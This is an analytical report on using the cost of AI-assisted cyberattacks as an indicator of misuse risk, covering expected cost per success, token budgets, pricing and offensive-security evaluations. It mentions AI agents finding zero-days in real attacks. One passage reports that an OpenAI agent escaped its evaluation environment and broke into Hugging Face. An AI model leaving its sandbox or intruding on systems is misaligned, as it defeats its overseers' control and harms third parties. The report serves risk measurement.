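# The Cost of AI-Assisted Cyberattacks as an Indicator of Misuse Risk

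## What is measured, and why cost might matter

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model does part of the work, such as finding a weakness in a program or writing code to exploit it. This work used to require specialists, who are few and expensive. Now that models can do some of it, the companies and institutes that test them have begun to publish the dollars spent per flaw found or the hours needed per working attack. A fall in either figure might indicate that misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI systems to attack others, will rise.

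There is a reasonable argument for treating the cost of AI-assisted attacks as an indicator of misuse risk. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, argues in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that software is full of undiscovered flaws because looking for them was too slow, too expensive or less profitable than shipping new features. If that is right, the expense has incidentally protected users. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold (it shows no calculation), while large organisations still take 30 to 60 days to install fixes. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on the blog Schneier on Security in October 2025, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued that once finding and exploiting flaws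 takes less skill, money and time, rare expertise becomes widely available and average criminals gain most. They conceded that attacks might not develop in the way they feared.

### One vulnerability from discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, lets a person who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Theori's AI-assisted scanner had helped to find it.

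On that day Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix available yet. On 1 April the kernel's developers added a patch to the main version of the code, which made Copy Fail an n-day, a vulnerability that has been publicly disclosed or patched. A patch protects only the systems where it is installed, and some major versions of Linux had still not shipped theirs when Tenable wrote about the flaw after its public disclosure on 29 April. A week before disclosure, the flaw had received the CVE number CVE-2026-31431, a public identifier that lets vendors, researchers and government agencies confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

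An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept shows only that the vulnerability can be exploited. A working proof of concept for the Copy Fail vulnerability was public within 24 hours of disclosure, according to UCLA's notice *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 1 May, according to the timeline in Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*.

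CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue when it has evidence of active exploitation, and gives federal agencies a deadline for fixing it. For four vulnerabilities in October 2026, the deadline was three days, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). The firm VulnCheck keeps a separate KEV catalogue. A listed vulnerability may have few victims. Palo Alto Networks had seen only "very limited exploitation" of its own flaw in the October batch. Microsoft had observed limited activity involving Copy Fail, mostly people testing the proof of concept, according to OffSeq's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins*.

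An attack can also come before the flaw it exploits is officially listed. On 8 September 2026 an attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, gave a team of AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia to break into. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works in steps, choosing each step based on the last result. The harness is the software that runs the agent, supplies its tools and checks the result. Here the harness was Cairn, an open-source program for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies pay for to test their defences. The agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, and went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, as Constantin reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026). CISA listed the flaw on 23 November, more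 than ten weeks after the attack.

Eleven minutes understates what this break-in took. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the same agents spent about 16 hours on a database server at one university, and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, all without success. Those hours also cost money, so evaluators who want a fair figure use the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

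Much of that cost comes from tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sellers commonly charge by the token. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. The blogger dyb argues in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit* that tokens are the first usable unit of attackers' labour, because they are counted automatically, sellers publish their prices, and the count covers a whole operation. This seems right, but different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their counts are not exactly comparable.

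### The conditions between a cheap success and an attack

Suppose that a laboratory reports that a model can produce a certain kind of exploit for $50. For this to result in harm to someone, a number of things have to be true:

1. A model can do the task.
2. An attempt costs no more than the attacker can spend.
3. The attacker can get hold of the model.
4. The attack pays, in money or in something else that the attacker wants.
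5. Somebody actually tries.
6. The attack succeeds against a real target.

The $50 figure is evidence about only one item on the list, affordability. It presupposes that the model is capable of the attack, since without a success there would be no cost to report. Whether an attack is profitable depends partly on its cost, but also on what the attacker stands to gain and the risk of getting caught, which laboratory tests don't measure. The gain also depends on whether the attacker can reuse the exploit. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) analyses thieves who use a single vulnerability against many installations of the same product. For such thieves, even an expensive exploit may be profitable.

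Price cuts also stop widening access once almost anyone can afford an attempt. If the price of an attempt falls from $50,000 to $50, many more people can afford it. If it then falls to $5, few, if any, others gain access, although those already trying can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. The same proportional drop may therefore matter much more at one point in a series than at another.

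The remaining conditions can fail however low the cost is. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical vulnerability within six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto reported the vulnerability. The capability was available to anyone at no cost, but no attack followed because he did not want one.

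According to CERT-EU, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and chose to give access only to twelve launch partners and some 40 other organisations for defensive work. A criminal therefore could not simply buy a run at the price Anthropic's own researchers faced. CERT-EU expects such barriers to be temporary because open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) have been catching up with closed ones.

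Attackers also leave most vulnerabilities unexploited. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Some attempts also fail. Google describes an attacker who had an exploit ready for wide-scale use, and believes that its discovery of the exploit may have stopped the plan.

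A cost figure can understate the danger as well as overstate it, because attackers need not bear the cost that the laboratory measured. Help Net Security reports in the same article that an AI agent built by Hacktron, working on the defenders' side, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, which defenders had paid to find, within four days of its public disclosure. The price of an exploit also has little bearing on attacks that get in by other means. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in which AI agents did not rely on any single CVE and got in through weak passwords, faulty settings and administrative pages left open to the internet.

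Access, payoff and the decision to try all presuppose a person who wants something, so misuse of AI by people should be separated from incidents in which an agent under test does something nobody authorised. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left the closed environment of an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. dyb considers the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face logged over four and a half days the most useful number yet on what an intrusion by an agent involves. That may be true as a measure of effort, but no attacker had picked Hugging Face as a target or weighed the expense against a gain, so a change in price would not have altered anyone's decision. Such incidents are relevant to how AI developers control their own systems, while this report is concerned with people such as the operator of the Cairn agents, who chose the targets and set the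 goal.

### Three families of indicator

The MONAI Label case became known because Amazon found a server that the attacker had left open to the internet without a login. Researchers can rarely read an attacker's own logs, so they rely on three kinds of indirect indicators.

To measure cost and speed in the laboratory, researchers give a model a task and record the money, tokens and time it uses. They can repeat the test on a new model and keep everything else fixed, which nobody can do with real crime. The results measure capability and affordability only on the tasks the researchers chose, against targets that may be easier or harder than real ones.

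Records of real exploitation include the KEV catalogues and counts published by security companies. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Such records cover attacks that were carried out and detected, but they rarely show what an attack cost or whether it involved AI. CVE records have no standard tag even for flaws that AI discovered.

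Market prices are what buyers pay for vulnerabilities and exploits. Companies offer rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws in their products, and brokers and governments buy exploits for use. Prices are attractive as evidence because they come from real transactions between people who know the trade. However, they reflect demand and scarcity as well as the cost of production, so a price can rise while production gets cheaper.

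### Attacker cost as a measure of security

Cryptographers were the first to judge a system by what it would cost to break. They estimate the expense for an adversary with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods, and call a cipher strong if that expense exceeds what the secret is worth. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed doing the same for ordinary software, and defined a system's "cost to break" as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it.

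Nobody can observe the cost to break a product directly, so Schechter used rewards to set bounds on it. If someone offers a reward for a working exploit and buys one for $10,000 (an illustrative sum), a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $10,000. For the lower bound, a developer offers a standing reward for every new vulnerability in its product and fixes each one until the reports stop. If the reward is $10,000 when they stop, anyone able to find another flaw for less would have collected it, so the cost to break is at least $10,000. The upper bound is hard to dispute, but the lower bound assumes that everyone with the necessary skill hears of the offer and prefers the reward to any other use of the flaw, which is doubtful for an intelligence service.

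Schechter's definition adds together the costs of discovery and exploitation. By January 2005, the security researcher Dave Aitel was arguing that the big expense for attackers was coding reliable exploits, not finding flaws, according to *More on Economic Analysis of Vulnerabilities* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). The distinction matters for AI because a model may make one stage cheap and leave the other almost as expensive as before.

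For a time, raising the attacker's cost was an explicit aim. Hawkes (2016), in *What Makes Software Exploitation Hard?*, described the mission of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, as "make 0day hard". Mark Dowd, another researcher, told Threatpost that protections in modern systems were a large burden on exploit developers. Costs were expected to keep rising.

Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, and Sarah Zatko, a former US National Security Agency mathematician, presented the most ambitious attempt to measure this in *Measuring Adversary Costs to Exploit Commercial Software*, a talk at the 2016 Black Hat conference. Their non-profit laboratory, CITL, set out to measure how hard it is for an attacker to find a new exploit for a given program. Its software checked finished programs, without running them, against a list of more than 300 items, according to *A Famed Hacker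 Is Grading Thousands of Programs* (The Intercept, 2016). Most of the items were signs of careful or careless construction, and each program received a score from 0 to 100. In the scoring table the Zatkos showed that summer, a program lost 20 points for each standard protection its makers had left out and gained 5 if the compiler had replaced all of its risky functions with safer ones.

The score in that table ranks programs by how much trouble they would probably give an attacker. Despite the talk's title, nothing in the table is an amount of money, and the score cannot show whether 20 points represent a day's work or a month's. The Zatkos planned to check it by feeding large amounts of malformed input to a sample of programs, to see whether those with low scores crashed more. According to dyb, who had hoped the work would become a standard, it never went through peer review, and CITL stopped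 after publishing its analysis software in 2021.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which became standard, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. dyb complains that the field has treated this prediction as a measure of what an exploit costs to build. The two often diverge. A common flaw with free exploit code online costs almost nothing to use, attracts mass attacks and scores high. An exploit that takes over a phone without any action by its owner can sell for millions, but the flaws behind it score near zero because buyers use it sparingly against selected people. Unreported vulnerabilities have no CVE number, so EPSS had no score for the MONAI Label flaw on the day the agents found it.

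## How the cost of a success is calculated

Suppose that an attacker runs a model on the same task again and again until it succeeds. Each run costs C dollars on average and succeeds with probability p. Let E be the total that the attacker can expect to spend. The attacker pays C for the first run whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the run fails, and the attacker is back at the start, with E still to spend on average. So E = C + (1 − p)E, which simplifies to

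E = C / p

If a run costs $1 and one run in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $100 on average. Evaluators do not know the exact average cost of a run or its exact probability of success, so they estimate this expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all their runs by the number of successes.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for publishing this figure next to the success rate. Irregular is a security company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that succeeds 1% of the time may have the skill but show it only occasionally, in which case the main obstacle is the cost of running it enough times. The paper argues that people instead treat such a rate like an exam result and conclude that the model lacks the skill.

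### Two worked cases

Irregular gives the results of one unnamed model on two of its challenges. The first involves a program that uses a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. The model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so the expected cost per success is 3.81 / 0.017, or $224. In the second challenge, the model has to move between machines on a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at an average cost of $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success.

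The runs that succeeded cost much less, averaging $2.87 in the first challenge and $7.15 in the second. But the cost of the attack also includes the failed runs, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. For every success, the attacker also pays for about 58 failures in the first challenge and 23 in the second. Failures tend to cost more as well, because a model stops when it reaches the goal and otherwise continues until it hits a limit. In the second challenge the limit was 1,000 steps, and the figures imply that a failed run cost about $42, nearly six times as much as a successful one. Counting only the successful run would understate the cost by a factor of 78 in the first challenge and 135 in the second.

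Evaluators still publish the cost of successful runs alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, at equal prices per token, successful runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were substantially cheaper than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The expected cost per success probably fell too, because Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and Sol solved 34. How much it fell depends on the cost of the failed runs.

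In tests of GPT-5.2 reported in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), Irregular measured an average cost per success of $10.80 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. These averages exclude the money spent on challenges that the model did not solve. An average calculated this way can rise when a model gets better. If one model solves three challenges at $5 each, and its successor solves the same three at $4 each and a fourth, much harder one at $100, the average rises from $5 to $28.

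A similar effect may explain why the cost per success fell with one new model but not with the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol was slightly more capable than GPT-5.5, but that its successes cost about the same or slightly more. Sol had solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 could not. Without the cost of each challenge, it is impossible to tell whether that scenario raised Sol's average. A fair comparison would use only the challenges that both models solved.

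The $965 estimate also looks much more precise than it is, because it may rest on very few runs. Irregular does not give the number of runs behind its two cases, but one success in 24 runs would give the reported 4.16%. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.1% to 21%, and at $40.18 a run the expected cost could be anywhere between about $190 and $38,000. With two successes in 48 runs, the interval would be narrower but still wide.

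### How many runs an attacker would need

The expected cost is an average, so some attackers would spend less and others more. If runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the cryptographic challenge, where p is 1.7%, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 41 runs, which cost $156. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or $667. An attacker who budgeted exactly the expected $224 would have a little under a two-in-three chance of success. Whenever p is small, an even chance costs about 0.7 times the expected cost, and a 95% chance costs about three times the expected cost.

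Independence here means that each run has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. A laboratory can arrange this by restoring the target to its original state and giving the model no memory of earlier attempts, but an attacker cannot restore somebody else's server. The attacker may learn something from a failed run that helps in the next one. Later runs can also become harder, because the server's owner may notice the attempts, install a patch or change a setting between runs.

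The risk of detection limits how far an attacker can raise the chance of success by paying for more runs. If each failed run on the cryptographic challenge carried a 5% risk that the defenders would notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding would be only about 26%, however large the attacker's budget. With a 1% risk, it would be about 63%.

Independence also fails when p is an average over different tasks, some of which the model can never solve. If a model solves one task in half of its runs and another in none, its average success rate is 25%, so the formula predicts a 94% chance of success after ten runs, although ten runs will almost certainly solve the first task and will never solve the second. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct calculation, which finds the chance of success in k runs for each task from that task's own p and then averages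 the results.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get models to comply with harmful requests. On any single problem, failure became exponentially rarer, with each further attempt cutting the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. Averaged over all the problems, failure usually declined only as a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. The average declined more slowly because the very hard problems remained unsolved long after the others had been solved.

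CyberGym, a set of security tasks built from real open-source software, includes a part that asks a model to discover vulnerabilities nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered new vulnerabilities in 5% of the projects with one trial at each, and in over 33% with 30 trials. If every trial had a 5% chance of success regardless of the project, 30 independent trials would have found new vulnerabilities in about 79% of the projects. The lower actual figure suggests that the chance of success varied a great deal between projects, and that in some of them the model might never have found anything, however many trials it had.

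### When no run succeeds

If a model never succeeds, the expected cost per success can't be calculated, because the total cost would be divided by zero. The evaluator can still work out a lower bound. Suppose that n independent runs have all failed. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the success probability p is the value that gives n failures in a row a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n above about 30, this limit is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Since E = C / p, the expected cost per success is then at least C × n / 3, or one third of the total spent.

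For example, if 100 runs at $5 each all fail, p is probably below about 3% and the cost of a success above about $167. Irregular remarks that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2. If those sums paid for enough runs to apply the same calculation, the lower bounds on the cost of a success would be about $3,300 and $0.67.

Evaluators often leave out the figures needed to calculate this bound. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved nothing in two of the company's three test suites, one of multi-stage attacks and the other of open-ended research on real products. It gives neither the number of runs nor the amount spent, so a reader cannot tell whether a success would cost at least $50 or at least $50,000. The number of runs on each task matters too. A hundred failures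 spread evenly over 20 tasks put the average success rate below 3%, but with only five runs per task, the success rate on any one task could still be as high as 45%.

A model may also fail because it refuses. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran a range of models three times each on Cybench, a set of 39 exercises in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs, which cost $1.64 in total. The rule of three therefore puts the cost of a success above 55 cents, which is almost uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 runs and succeeded in the other 11. Because refusals cost almost nothing, it had the lowest cost per solved exercise of any model, $0.42, despite a success rate of 9.4%. In a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, Sol's success rate was 87.2%.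 Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the increase to verification alone, because other conditions may also have changed between the two dates. Even so, the early figures for both models mainly measured how often they attempted the exercises.

### How the token budget changes the result

The rule of three bounds the chance of success in runs of a given length. A model that fails within 2 million tokens might succeed within 50 million, so both C and p depend on when the evaluator stops the run.

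The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this dependence together with Irregular. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its own unpublished tasks, with unusually large budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The harness condensed the earlier history of long runs to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

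AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Even at the 50-million limit, a single run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but repeating such runs many times on many tasks is expensive. Evaluators who try to save money risk underestimating the model, including its time horizon (the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human).

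As the budget for each run grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. AISI and Irregular expected this pattern and found it on their difficult challenges. If the budget is very small, almost every run ends too early, and the cost of all the failures is divided among a few successes. If it is very large, much of the money pays for continuing runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from or is pursuing an approach that won't work.

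The logarithmic rule is enough to produce such a curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That works out at about 5.4 percentage points for each doubling. If every run used its whole budget, the tokens needed for one success would be as follows:

| Token budget per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
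| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 6 million | 13.5% | 44 million |
| 12 million | 18.9% | 63 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The rise would be less steep in practice, because successful runs stop early. Still, a success can be cheapest at a budget far below the one at which the model is most likely to succeed. An evaluator who tests only at 50 million tokens would measure this model's ability well but overstate the cost of a success more than fourfold.

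The expected cost of $965 for Irregular's network challenge may be overstated in the same way. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average and failed runs about $42. If all the successes cost less than $10, an attacker could stop every run at $10 without losing any of them, which would reduce the expected cost to about $240. The cost of successful runs can therefore suggest when to give up, but with only a handful of successes, nobody could be confident that the next one would also come early.

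Kassianik and colleagues tested the effect of a spending limit by rescoring finished runs, counting any that had spent more than $0.80 as failures. With that limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the Cybench exercises, compared with 86.4% under the original limit of $2.10. The published cost per solved exercise is $1.03 under the lower limit and $1.45 under the higher one. Those figures appear to include all three runs of each exercise, so the cost per successful run would be about a third as much, $0.34 and $0.48. The additional successes under the higher limit were more expensive than average. On the same basis, raising the limit produced about 12 more successful runs for $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each. Among other models, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from spending above $0.80, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had already solved most of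 the exercises for less.

An evaluator can spend extra money on more runs as well as on longer ones. In the main part of CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. When Anthropic applied the public leaderboard's limit of $2 in model fees per vulnerability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 28.9% of cases. Without the limit, and with 30 trials per task, it reproduced vulnerabilities in 66.7% of the programs. The 30 trials cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 each. Since each trial cost less than the old limit, most of the improvement probably came from repetition.

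Anthropic comments that real attackers are rarely limited to $2 and that $45 is still quite cheap. Both points are fair, but the additional successes were expensive compared with the first ones. Under the $2 limit, each reproduced vulnerability cost at most about $7. With 30 trials on every task, each cost about $67, although anyone who stopped at the first success would pay less. An attacker who needs a way into one particular program might accept the higher price, while one who would accept any program would do better to try each of them once.

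### Which attackers the measure fits

Expected cost per success suits an attacker who has many targets, needs no particular one and loses little by failing. The person who gave the Cairn agents a list of university servers was in roughly this position. Impossible targets matter less to such an attacker, because single runs against a hundred different systems will succeed at the average rate, whereas a hundred runs against one system may all fail. Irregular adds that defenders struggle to distinguish a serious attempt from failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and that many attackers with modest resources can afford an operation costing $100 or even $1,000. It concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved once the expected cost is manageable.

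That conclusion seems right for an attacker with a long list of targets, but it is too strong for a state-backed group trying to enter one well-guarded system. As Irregular acknowledges, a failed attempt against such a target can alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political scandal, so the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may matter more than the cost. For example, two models could both have an expected cost of $100 per success, with one succeeding in 1% of runs at $1 each and the other in 50% of runs at $50 each. An attacker who can make only three attempts before being noticed would have a 3% chance of success with the first model and an 88% chance with the second.

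When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of web application vulnerabilities, it counted only first-attempt successes, partly because a model that succeeds consistently may evade defences designed to detect attacks repeated on a large scale. But in its simulated networks, one success in 16 trials was enough to pass.

The cost per attempt (C) and the probability that an attempt succeeds (p) are worth publishing separately, because expected cost alone doesn't show whether an attacker with few attempts has become more likely to succeed. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* notes that the expected cost of breaking into a system can fall because attempts need fewer steps, because more of them succeed, or both. If each attempt becomes ten times cheaper and p stays at 1%, an attacker with a long list of targets can afford ten times as many attempts, but a group limited to three attempts on one guarded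 target still has about a 3% chance of success. If p instead rises from 1% to 10% and C stays the same, the expected cost falls by the same factor, but the group's chance rises to about 27%.

The cost per run and success rate measured in a laboratory don't directly apply to a real attack. An attacker with better tools may pay less per run than the evaluator did, and one who cannot reproduce the evaluator's harness may pay more. Irregular recommends a safety margin to account for better-equipped attackers. Live defences can raise the cost of a success by making each attempt longer and success less likely.

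## What the price of a run includes and leaves out

Evaluators usually take the cost of a run from the bill for the model's API, the interface through which programs send text to a model and pay by the token. The expected cost per success is therefore a product of two numbers:

cost per success = tokens per success × price per token

In the last section's example, a model that succeeded in 5% of its runs, at 2 million tokens each, needed 40 million tokens per success, which cost $34 at an average price of $0.85 per million. If a new model needs only 20 million tokens, the cost falls to $17 because the new model is better at the task. The cost also falls to $17 if the seller halves the price of the old model, even though that model is no better at the task than before.

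Only tokens per success is evidence of what a model can do, and only if the harness and the token budget stay the same. The price per token depends on the seller's costs, competitors and commercial plans. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Sonnet 5 launched at an introductory price that was due to rise by 50% on 1 September 2026, but Anthropic cancelled the increase. It would have raised the cost of an attack using Sonnet 5 by the same percentage, with no change in the model. A price change still matters for misuse, but it should not count as a change in capability.

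The cost can also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic has used a method that produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. Opus 4.7 has the same list price per token as Opus 4.6, so reading and writing the same text costs about 30% more.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot success against the number of tokens used, which keeps prices out of the result. They argue that both ends of such a curve matter for misuse, because the low end indicates what people with few resources could do and the high end indicates what well-funded groups could do. Anyone can later apply current prices to the curve if they know what kinds of token the runs used. Prices differ so much between kinds that a total token count alone is of little use.

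### The $12,500 run and the $85 run

In April 2026 AISI reported on ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. Mythos Preview's list price was $25 per million tokens it read (input) and $125 per million tokens it wrote (output), according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026). Breunig's $12,500 is what 100 million tokens would cost if all of them were billed at the output rate.

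McFadyen and colleagues explain that the limit of 100 million tokens covers input, output and reasoning, and that an agent reads far more than it writes. The model has no memory between steps, so the harness resends the history of the run each time. Suppose the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, of which the model writes 200. After 100 steps, the model has written 20,000 tokens and read about 5 million, so output makes up only 0.4% of the total.

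Most of this input repeats text that the seller's computers processed a moment earlier. Sellers can store the processed text temporarily in a cache and charge less when the model reads it again. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens for ordinary input, $25 for output, $6.25 for input that it also caches for five minutes, and $0.50 for input read from the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list in force from 31 August, confirms the $0.50 rate for both models.

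AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that a 100-million-token run on its ranges cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That is $0.85 per million tokens. No combination of ordinary input and output could average less than $5, so most of the tokens must have come from the cache. If all the others were ordinary input, the cached share would be 92%. If all the others were output, it would be 98.6%. At list prices, then, at least 92% of the tokens were cached input and at most 1.4% were output. The following mix, which is only one of many possibilities, gives about the right total:

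| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 95.5 million | $0.50 | $47.75 |
| New input stored in the cache | 4 million | $6.25 | $25.00 |
| Output | 0.5 million | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Total | 100 million | | $85.25 |

Breunig's method would have put the cost of an Opus run at $2,500, about 29 times the $85 that AISI reported. The rest of the gap between $85 and $12,500 comes from Mythos Preview's list price, which was five times that of Opus. If Mythos Preview used the same mix of tokens, and its cache prices were in the usual proportion to its input price, a full run cost about $425. Crosley similarly estimates a few hundred dollars. The $425 estimate is rough because the models differ and Mythos Preview may have written more at each step, but $12,500 is an upper limit.

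These figures are prices per run, not per completed attack. As Crosley points out, none of the models that AISI priced finished the range, and AISI has published no price for a run that did, so the $85 is the price of a failed attempt. If all ten of Opus 4.6's runs failed at that price, the expected cost per success is at least about $330, with 95% confidence. Mythos Preview finished three of its first ten attempts, which would imply about $1,400 per completed attack at $425 per run, or about $42,000 at Breunig's price.

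Breunig also concluded that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits in their own systems than attackers will spend. This still holds after the correction to his price, because cheaper tokens help both sides, but only if more tokens keep producing more results. The programmer antirez replies that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than extra computing power. When he tried weak models on a subtle flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, they guessed at familiar kinds of error but did not identify how two errors combined to cause the flaw. If a weak model can never solve a task, no number of tokens will produce a success, however low their price. The cost of a success would then depend on which model an attacker can get.

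### Price cuts without a gain in capability

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 60% less than Mythos Preview's list price. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic describes the new price as less than half the old one. If the two models used the same number of input and output tokens and succeeded equally often, the cost per success would fall by 60%. Mythos 5 may also be more capable, but the price cut is not evidence of that. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both models on the same tasks and compare the tokens they need per success.

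The cost of a long run can also fall while the headline prices stay the same. Mythos 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Mythos 5, but Anthropic cut the price of cached input from $1.00 per million tokens to $0.25, which greatly lowers the cost of a run for an agent that gets nearly all its input from the cache. The table below shows the cost of the same illustrative mix of 100 million tokens at each model's rates. The cache prices for Mythos Preview are estimates based on Anthropic's usual ratios.

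| Model | Cached input | New input stored in the cache | Output | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25 | $85 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $2.50 | $31.25 | $125 | $426 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50 | $171 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $0.25 | $12.50 | $50 | $99 |

The cost of the run falls by 77% from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, although the number of tokens stays the same. Someone who plotted only dollars per success might mistake this for a fourfold improvement in the models' ability to attack.

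Even a single model has several prices. Anthropic charges half the standard rate for Claude Opus 5.5 when the buyer can wait for the results, and twice the standard rate for its fastest output. An evaluator who reports a cost in dollars should therefore also report the number of tokens of each kind and the date of the price list, so others can recalculate the cost at new prices.

### The price of open-weight models

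AISI also priced two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose cyber capabilities it places 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Neither finished the range. AISI compared each with an older closed model of roughly similar ability, both on a range run of 100 million tokens and on shorter tasks that both models in the pair solved every time:

| Models | Range run | Per task solved by both |
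|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

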